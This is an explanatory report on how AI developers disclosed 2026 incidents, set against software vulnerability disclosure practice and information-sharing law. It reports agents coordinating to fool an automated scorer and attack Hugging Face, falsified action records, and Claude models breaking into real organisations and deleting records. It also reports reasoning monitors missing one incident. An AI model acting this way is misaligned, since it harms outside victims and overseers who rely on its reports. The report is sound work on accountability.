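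Published accounts showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Some agents assigned tasks to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI said in its notice of 21 July that the models wanted the test's solutions, and in its August report it still described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already knew how to produce the data that served as proof of success, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that mainly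 want to fool the scorer.

The reports also seem to differ on whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their collection, in which the recorded result of an action was false. These were small tests, and both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use other logs. Neither report settles the question, which matters to anyone planning to reconstruct an incident from an agent's records.

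Another comparison raises doubts about the test itself. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 percent of its tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Yet models have produced correct answers to all but 198. Either the creators' estimate is too high or models have received credit for about 70 tasks, and perhaps many more, that they did not solve as intended. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method. If it is correct, scores on this test overstate the ability it was meant to measure.

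The outsiders' report also has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that these agents made mistakes, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and could in principle have lied. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

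The six days at OpenAI revealed a good deal about what the agents did but very little about whether something similar will happen again. METR has proposed a wider kind of investigation that, according to The Decoder, would trace misbehavior back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI's notice. It describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet. In three cases, Claude had broken into real organisations while taking hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

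In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

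Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than in what the models were disposed to do. It was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped by itself.

In September, after more study, Anthropic took back much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model that had stopped by itself, it continued the attack most of the time, so the encouraging result in July may have been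 luck.

The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post did not mention. It discloses a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. As in the METR investigation, an AI model from the family being investigated did much of the reading. The review found no further cases as serious.

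The first notices from Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a broadly accurate outline of events but a doubtful explanation of why the models had acted as they did. Anthropic blames the weakness of its first analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly. A company could publish just as fast and avoid this problem by first describing what its models did, then explaining why only after testing the explanation.

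Another incident makes the July explanation look even weaker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, so a mistaken belief that it was offline probably doesn't explain its actions.

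Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### How long everything took

The companies' posts give enough information to work out most of the delays. In the table, the time in brackets after a detection date is how long the activity had been going on by then, and the time in brackets after a publication date is how long the company had known about it.

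| Event | Began | Detected | Affected party told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents use a message board in training | 12 May | About 26 May (2 weeks) | Not stated | 5 August (10 weeks) |
| OpenAI: agents take over the package server | 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | 6 July, the software's maker | August (at least a month) |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8 days) | 20 July | 21 July (2 days) |
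| Anthropic: first three break-ins | April | 24 July (about 3 months) | 27 July | 30 July (6 days) |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August (about 7 months) | By September | September (some weeks) |

The companies usually took much longer to notice attacks on outsiders than to publish accounts of them. A deadline that started when the company detected an incident would have made little difference to the first three Anthropic cases, where the victims waited about three months for a warning and then three more days. Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July but had reached only two by the time it published.

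By contrast, OpenAI's staff noticed its internal events within days or weeks, but the public did not hear about them until August. No outside company was known to have been broken into, so OpenAI may have seen no one to warn except JFrog. But an agent that takes over its developer's server might well attack someone else's next, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face six days after the company discovered the takeover. The Frontier Model Forum would probably leave an event like the takeover to voluntary sharing, while Wei and Heim's broader definition of an incident would include it.

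The dates in the table come from the companies because press accounts were not always exact. In early September, Nolan (2026) described two incidents as reported in late July, one of them at the UK institute. Anthropic had reported three on 30 July, and the institute's report followed on 4 August. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, but Anthropic says Claude used a connection that someone had left open. Fortune gave METR's period as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier days that were formally in scope.

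Tallies also depend on what people count. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs and three hacked organisations, but 15 systems ran the malicious package. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, although it involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says those agents also used accounts on four other services. Ranking companies by their number of incidents would therefore give very little indication of which company's models had done the most damage.

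### Did one disclosure lead to another?

OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly prompted Anthropic's first report. Anthropic says it began its review in response to the disclosure, and it started on 23 July, two days afterwards. The oldest of the three cases had gone unnoticed since April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic might have looked anyway, but its account is more believable because it credits a competitor with prompting a search that Anthropic could have done earlier.

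Staff found the fourth case while checking whether they had collected all the transcripts that METR, an outside organization, needed for its review.

Hugging Face's notice had a smaller effect on OpenAI. It prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert two days later, and at first nobody there connected the alert with the notice. The companies found the connection by comparing credentials privately. The public notice may have made that conversation easier, though OpenAI would presumably have asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials anyway.

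Other disclosures followed over the next few months, but their timing alone does little to show that earlier ones prompted them. The UK institute published its report five days after Anthropic's, but an organisation investigating its own incident could easily publish in the same week by coincidence. Showing that one disclosure caused another would require evidence such as Anthropic's statement or a record of when the second organisation started investigating.

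OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have shared a warning through its members-only channel, but neither company's first notice shows that this happened earlier. OpenAI's notice of 21 July doesn't mention the Forum, and Anthropic's post of 30 July credits the public disclosure without mentioning a private warning. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so there could have been a private warning, but if so, it apparently didn't prompt Anthropic to search its records.

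Private disclosure did work for the software flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw the day after finding that agents had exploited it, and later reported others. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted that JFrog had released a software update fixing eight flaws reported by OpenAI. The detailed report came out a month later, so other users of the software had time to install the fixes first.

### What a short alert would have left out

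If OpenAI had privately told other developers on 20 July that agents in a hacking test had reached the internet through a package server, and advised them to check their logs, that would probably have been enough to start Anthropic's review. OpenAI's public notice contained little more technical detail than this, and Anthropic began searching within two days. A short private alert to the right companies could therefore have provided the strongest practical benefit of disclosure in this case.

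However, a private alert among developers would not have reached other people who could use the information. Hugging Face released a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. The security company Elastic then matched each stage of the attack to rules that its customers can switch on to detect similar behavior. Elastic has a product to sell, and its post doesn't show that the rules have stopped an attack, but the company did turn the published details into detection rules that other companies could use.

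The long reports included several facts that no alert would have, most importantly that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Hugging Face could not have discovered this from its own logs, and the outside investigators were not allowed to examine how OpenAI had responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage stressed that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the break-in.

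Readers also learned more about whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the test, but Hugging Face had to infer this from the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in to help the group.

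A developer who read only OpenAI's report might put too much trust in AI monitors that read models' reasoning, which OpenAI plans to rely on heavily. Anthropic tested monitors of this kind on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. OpenAI's monitors may be better, though, or its agents' reasoning may describe their actions more accurately.

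Anthropic also rebuilt parts of its incidents as tests for other models. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real behavior, but they give customers some evidence that the problem has become less common without going away. Anthropic also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can dispute its interpretation. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

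### What publication cost the companies

The harm an incident does to a company is hard to separate from the harm of publishing it. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies would have had reason to pause even if nobody outside had known about the incidents.

OpenAI also could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret for long. The victim had told the police and the public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and the victim had evidence pointing to an OpenAI server. OpenAI had much more choice about whether to reveal the warnings it had missed in May and June, and those missed warnings led to some of its worst headlines.

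Anthropic had more to lose by being open, because the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. It had to tell them, but it could have told the public much less. The office of US congressman Greg Casar soon used Anthropic's own answers to criticize it, arguing in a follow-up letter to the company that one incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. The letter also drew on Anthropic's description of how Mythos 5 had reasoned its way out of a correct conclusion.

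These criticisms are fair, and outsiders could not have made them without the disclosures. Answering a congressman's letter takes time and may lead to something more serious, but it is a modest penalty for breaking into several organisations. The class action over slowing down AI development, described earlier, is not about these incidents. None of the companies estimates in its reports how many customers or how much revenue it lost because of the disclosures.

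Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement while they were drafting, editing and negotiating cuts. They stand by their conclusions, but they depended on OpenAI for access and hope to be invited back.

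## What did software security learn from disclosing vulnerabilities?

People who find software flaws and the companies that sell the software have argued for more than thirty years about when to publish those flaws. Researchers have also measured some of what happens after publication, and that kind of evidence is still scarce for AI models.

### How deadlines came about

In the early 1990s, someone who found a security flaw usually reported it privately to the vendor or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports on to vendors. A vendor could ignore a report with few consequences because its customers didn't know about the flaw. Frustrated researchers began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They sometimes included working attack code, and often posted before the vendor had released a *patch*, an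 update that repairs the flaw. Supporters of this practice, called *full disclosure*, said it forced vendors to act and let users take precautions. Opponents said it left users defenceless against attackers who read the same lists.

As a compromise, CERT/CC decided in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after first reporting it to the vendor, even if no patch was ready. Since it started in 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days. Its researchers had previously tried other approaches, including waiting to publish until the vendor had finished a fix. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors responded better to deadlines than to anything else the team's researchers had tried.

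Project Zero has adjusted its disclosure deadline several times. Google (2015) noted that vendors who missed the deadline usually released a patch soon afterwards, and Project Zero began allowing 14 extra days to vendors who had nearly finished a patch. In 2021 it moved to a "90+30" rule, which gives users 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the technical details.

In July 2025, Project Zero started a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The team wanted to close what it calls the "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025). For example, a chip maker may finish a patch long before phone makers include it in their updates, which leaves users exposed in the meantime. Phone makers that see the notice can ask the chip maker about the flaw.

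Willis expected more public attention to unfixed flaws but denied that the notices would help attackers, since they contain no technical detail. This is convincing for one flaw in a large product, but less so when there are many notices. Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that the team reported 14 flaws in Apple's image codecs, the code that opens picture files, on 25 August 2026 alone. An attacker could reasonably conclude that the codecs contained more.

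### How coordinated disclosure works

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* means telling the vendor of a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Some people, including Project Zero, use the term more narrowly, for an approach in which nobody publishes before a fix exists. Under Project Zero's current rules, a typical case goes like this:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the 90 days begin.
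2. Project Zero publishes its short notice about a week later.
3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, then writes and tests a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch and tells users to install it.
5. Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch.

If the vendor releases its patch on day 60, the details are published on day 90. If it has no patch by day 90 and isn't about to release one, the details are published then, and users have to protect themselves without one, perhaps by switching off a feature. If the vendor uses the grace period and releases its patch on day 100, the details are published on day 120. The two sides can also agree to publish earlier.

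The timetable is much shorter when attackers are already using the flaw. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor then has seven days to release a patch, with three days' grace, and publication is set for day 37 if the patch arrives during the grace period. Secrecy protects users less once attackers know about a flaw, and users who hear about it can at least take precautions.

Disclosing a flaw that affects several vendors takes more negotiation. The finder can write to each vendor or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to work out who is affected, pass on the report and agree on a common publication date. If one vendor publishes early, it exposes the other vendors' customers. A larger group is also more likely to leak, and the slowest member can hold up the rest. Sometimes the flaw is in code that all the vendors use, and its maintainers can write one patch for everyone.

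### Whether vendors patch faster

Supporters of full disclosure had claimed that publicity makes vendors work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that kept a public database of flaws. It found that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

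The team also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, that open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors, and that vendors responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. Vendors may answer a trusted coordinator more quickly, CERT/CC's own analysis may help them, or CERT/CC may have taken on flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway. The researchers worked at the university that hosts CERT/CC, which gave them good access to the data but also some stake in the findings. They later revised the study for a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

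Project Zero's own figures fit the claim that deadlines work. The figures come from different periods, and the last row covers only the 2026 reports whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November.

| Flaws counted | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | No patch in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by February 2015 | 154 | 85% | Did not exist yet | Not counted |
| Reported since the grace period began | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
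| Reported in 2026, deadline passed | 46 | 80% | 7% | 13% |

In the second row, the team counted 96.9 percent of flaws as fixed "under deadline", but about one in eight of those fixes came during the grace period. The share fixed within 90 days was about the same as in 2015. Google also reported in 2015 that vendors had met the deadline for 95 percent of the flaws that were both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. That figure makes the policy look more effective than it was, because only four and a half months had passed and a flaw that took six months to fix could not have been in the sample.

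Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351, whether on time or not, and had declined to fix 14. Schoen warns that the team's researchers choose their own targets, so a change in the numbers may come from a change in what they study. The 2026 numbers are also small, but five of the six unfixed flaws in the last row are in Android or Google's Pixel phones, and Project Zero had reported two of those in mid-March. A public deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a quick fix, even when the finder and the vendor belong to the same company.

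None of these figures include a comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline, so Arora and colleagues' patching study is better evidence that disclosure makes vendors patch faster. The figures also count a flaw as fixed when the vendor says it is. For 46 of the 57 flaws that vendors fixed in 2026, the tracker lists the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown".

### Whether attacks increase

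Opponents of full disclosure worried about attackers, and two studies have looked at how attackers responded. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so attacks are fairly easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The researchers collected traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to the known signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. In each period, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

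They first compared how attacks on each group of flaws changed from one period to the next. By this method, publishing a secret flaw brought 0.74 more attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public brought 0.48 fewer. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, brought 0.25 more, but this increase could have been due to chance.

The finding about patches did not hold up well. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, patching a published flaw seemed to *increase* attacks by 0.17 a day. A model that also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch reversed the result again, with an estimated reduction of about 31 attacks a day. That estimate can't be taken literally, because the honeypots recorded an average of only 0.45 attacks a day on published flaws without a patch.

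The results are unstable partly because the honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. A patch also protects people who install it but helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what the vendor changed. When a patch accompanied publication, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one. This supports Project Zero's decision to give users time to install a patch before it publishes the details, although attackers who can read the patch may not need to wait for them.

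Keeping flaws secret didn't prevent attacks either. The honeypots recorded attacks on 17 percent of the secret flaws, 8 percent of the published ones and 3 percent of the patched ones, counting each flaw once per period. Many of the patched flaws were years old and had probably lost their appeal, so these percentages don't show that publication deters attackers. But some attackers clearly knew about unannounced flaws, so a vendor can't assume that an unpublished flaw is safe.

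In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws published immediately with flaws reported first to vendors or security companies. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same.

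Attacks also ended sooner. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that defenders put countermeasures in place earlier, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better, but full disclosure harms some firms more than others. A firm with a good security team may gain from an early warning, while a small firm that takes months to update faces attacks sooner. Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, probably because defenders were overstretched, which is a concern if AI tools find flaws in large batches.

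### Why the attack studies disagree

A honeypot study by Arora and colleagues found that publishing flaws increased attacks, while Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks. Both results could be correct, because the honeypot study compared secret flaws with published ones, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes to publication. The flaws in both of their groups eventually became known.

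The honeypot study also relied on short snapshots. A snapshot taken soon after publication would show an increase in attacks even if publication only made them happen earlier and the total over the life of the flaw stayed the same. Mitra and Ransbotham's larger sample makes their study better evidence on total attacks at ordinary firms. Neither study provides much evidence about a spy agency that uses a secret flaw against a few chosen targets, because honeypots can't record attacks aimed at a particular organisation and intrusion detection systems can easily miss attacks they have no signature for.

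The evidence supports telling the vendor first and setting a deadline. Publicity makes vendors work faster, and early publication mostly seems to change when attacks happen. There is much less evidence on whether the deadline should be 45 days or 90.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI, with standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for people who look for flaws. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of problems and offer a *safe harbour*, a legal promise limiting how they could use a good-faith report against the person who made it. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone it affects.

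In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of that infrastructure. They first compared 12 reporting forms from AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers, 14 academics and one person from the Frontier Model Forum. The experts tried prototypes, answered written questions and discussed the design, rather than giving formal interviews. Security researchers also used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier.

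The forms had little in common. One of OpenAI's had 7 fields, while MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers they needed to know the model's version and how the finder had accessed it, since the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which anyone working to a deadline would need to know.

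Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that these channels existed. Longpre and colleagues partly blame this for the habit of posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. In the 1990s, people who found vulnerabilities went public on Bugtraq because vendors ignored them. AI researchers may be repeating that history for a different reason, since some of them don't know whom to tell.

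The study also found "little evidence" that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects their models. The researchers suspect competitive motives. Yet their comparison lists eight of the 12 reporting systems as coordinating with other organisations, including forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A form can allow for coordination without anyone practising it, which would explain the difference. The finding is also limited to what outsiders can see. Members of the Frontier Model Forum say they exchange jailbreaks confidentially, so some reports may reach more developers than their finders know. But a finder who tells only one developer can't be sure that others will hear about the flaw, especially those outside the Forum.

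FLARE-AI lets the person who finds a flaw keep the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it produces a report that computers can read. Three yes-or-no questions are used to sort reports: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

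Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they have a stake in finding that existing forms don't work well. Sending one report to many recipients could also make leaks more likely. The finder, who may know little about the recipients, has to decide which of them to trust with a working attack.

### What carries over to AI

If an outside researcher, rather than Larkfield's staff, had found the jailbreak, a private report and a deadline would probably have helped for the same reason they help with software. Larkfield's managers would have had to find time for the repair, knowing that customers would soon hear about any delay. The dates would also have given outsiders a record by which to judge the company.

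Deploying a fix should be easier for hosted AI models than for software. A software patch protects only the people who install it, but when Larkfield changes the filter on its own servers, the change protects everyone who uses the model there, so Larkfield doesn't need to give users 30 days to update. Attackers also can't compare the old and new code, though they can see that the model now refuses their request. Neither advantage applies to models that people have downloaded.

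Coordinating several developers would be harder. Software vendors whose products have the same flaw can often use one patch because they share the code. Larkfield and its two competitors may share a weakness without sharing any code, so each would have to build and test its own fix. A coordinator could agree on a disclosure date with them but couldn't give them a fix. Longpre and colleagues think AI developers could make more use of CERT/CC and similar bodies, which already handle such agreements.

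The seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already exploiting would cover Larkfield's jailbreak, but it suits this case poorly. Publishing a software flaw quickly helps because the people at risk can protect their own computers. Members of the public can't install anything that protects them from a stranger with a toxin, so rapid publication would mainly help the businesses that use the model, and Larkfield could warn them without publishing the jailbreak's text.

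A software vulnerability report normally includes a demonstration that the attack works, but with an AI model the demonstration may itself be dangerous or illegal, such as a recipe for a toxin. Even possessing child sexual abuse material may be a crime, so FLARE-AI does not accept reports containing it and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Only one of the 12 existing forms in the survey gave any guidance on handling such material.

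### When "fixed" has no agreed test

The 90+30 rule depends on knowing when the vendor has fixed the flaw. For most software flaws, the finder can run the original attack against the patched version and examine what changed. Software patches sometimes fail, but the finder and vendor usually agree on what would count as a fix. They may disagree about a jailbreak, because repairs usually only make the attack work less often.

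Suppose the jailbreak worked in 60 percent of attempts before the repair and works in 2 percent afterwards. Larkfield might call that fixed. But if each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. If the rate were 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance would be about 5 percent. Whether the repair is good enough therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before Larkfield suspends the account, so a fair test would have to cover the monitoring as well as the filter.

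If Larkfield tries 100 variations and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of variation its testers had thought of. A model that refused every question about chemistry would also pass, so the test also has to measure how many legitimate requests the filter blocks.

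Without an agreed threshold for when a flaw counts as fixed, each side can choose the one that suits it. Larkfield could declare the flaw fixed on day 20 to start the 30-day countdown and get good publicity, or say on day 200 that it was still working on it and ask the finder to stay silent. The finder could reject any repair that an attacker might beat once in ten thousand attempts.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behavior that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is deliberately broad, but a developer and a finder may read an implicit policy differently. Software has a similar problem, since vendors sometimes mark a report "Working as Intended" or "Won't Fix". Of the 376 flaws that Schoen counted, vendors marked 14, or fewer than 4 percent,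 "Won't Fix". The share could well be higher for AI models, because developers have to judge whether an answer is harmful as well as whether it breaks a rule.

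## How well have closed information-sharing groups worked?

Most of what members of closed groups exchange stays secret, so researchers have less data on these groups than on the publication of software flaws, where they can use records such as patch dates. But some groups have run for decades, and auditors, economists and courts have examined parts of their work. Their findings give a rough idea of what AI developers can expect from a group of their own.

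### Sector centers in the United States

In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting systems the economy depends on, such as banking and electricity. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive encouraged each industry to set up a center that would collect information about attacks, analyse it and pass it on. These centers became the ISACs. Financial firms launched theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

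A bank that finds a new piece of malware can report it to FS-ISAC through a secure website, under its own name or anonymously. The center's analysts check the report, add what they know from other sources, and send members an alert with advice on what to do. Members may pass the alert on only as far as its traffic light label allows. Anonymity works better here than it would in the Frontier Model Forum, because the center has thousands of members.

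Members usually say they gain early warning and someone to call at another firm. They often cite the attacks that began in September 2012, when hackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. The attackers moved from one set of banks to another over several months, so the first victims could tell the next ones what the traffic looked like and how to filter it. This account is believable, but it comes from people who run or pay for the service, and nobody knows how the later banks would have done without the warnings.

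### The 2015 Act

Company lawyers worried that sharing could lead to lawsuits, and in December 2015 Congress tried to reassure them with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the network address an attacker uses, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks that address. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections for companies that share them:

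- Private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging this information with each other.
- They are protected from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, and for disclosing personal information that relates to a threat.
- The public cannot obtain what they share through freedom-of-information requests.
- They keep any legal privilege and trade secret protection that the information had.
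- Federal agencies may use it only for limited purposes. These are mainly cybersecurity, but the Act also lets agencies use it to respond to threats of death or serious injury and to prosecute certain crimes.

Before sharing information under the Act, a company has to remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company can also have permission to share without being protected against lawsuits. The government has had to explain the details repeatedly, most recently in CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024), which clarified the rules for certain types of information.

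The antitrust protection doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans, so it would not remove the boycott risk in the model-copying case.

Larkfield's jailbreak might not qualify as an indicator under the Act. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the definition includes a method of defeating a security control, or that it doesn't, because the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system, or the data in it, from being stolen, altered or made unavailable. Larkfield's filter protects the public from a toxin, and the customer who got past it did no damage to Larkfield's computers. A warning that an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon is even further from the definition, so the Act probably covers only part of what members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share.

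### What happened when the Act lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before Donald Trump signed another extension on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this extension as retroactive to the original expiry, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that it changed only the end date.

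A stopgap funding law then moved the Act's end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The House-passed annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate had not started debating its own version of the bill, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

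Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the six-week lapse in the protections in 2025 seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. That is a reason to be a little sceptical of industry groups' warnings, especially since the ISACs had operated for some sixteen years before the Act existed. But the lapse is weak evidence of how much the protections matter, because six weeks is a short time, nobody published counts from before and after, and companies may have guessed that Congress would restore the protections retroactively, as it eventually did.

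A lapse could do more damage to a new scheme than to an established one, because companies are not yet in the habit of using it. The associations that wrote to House leaders in July argued that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI, depends on the Act. They said the administration itself had made this clear.

### ANCHOR-CI and the missing legal shield

Companies also meet officials in groups, and there is a separate dispute over the legal status of those meetings. For almost twenty years, they took place under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reports that industry representatives later said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government.

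On 1 July 2026, DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It will run for two years, and DHS can renew it. CISA manages its four types of council, which cover single sectors, problems that affect several sectors, industries that don't fit into one sector, and regions. AI developers have no sector of their own, so the new types could give them a place to meet hospitals and electricity companies. In the CyberScoop opinion piece *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee suggests AI threats as a subject for one of the councils.

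Several people in industry object that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protection that CIPAC gave them. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said that industry leaders had relied on that protection when they discussed sensitive weaknesses. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water sector's ISAC, called its absence concerning. In CyberScoop's *Sources*, published in January, an unnamed former DHS official claimed that CIPAC protected a company speaking to many agencies and other companies at once, while the 2015 Act covers only conversations between one company and the government.

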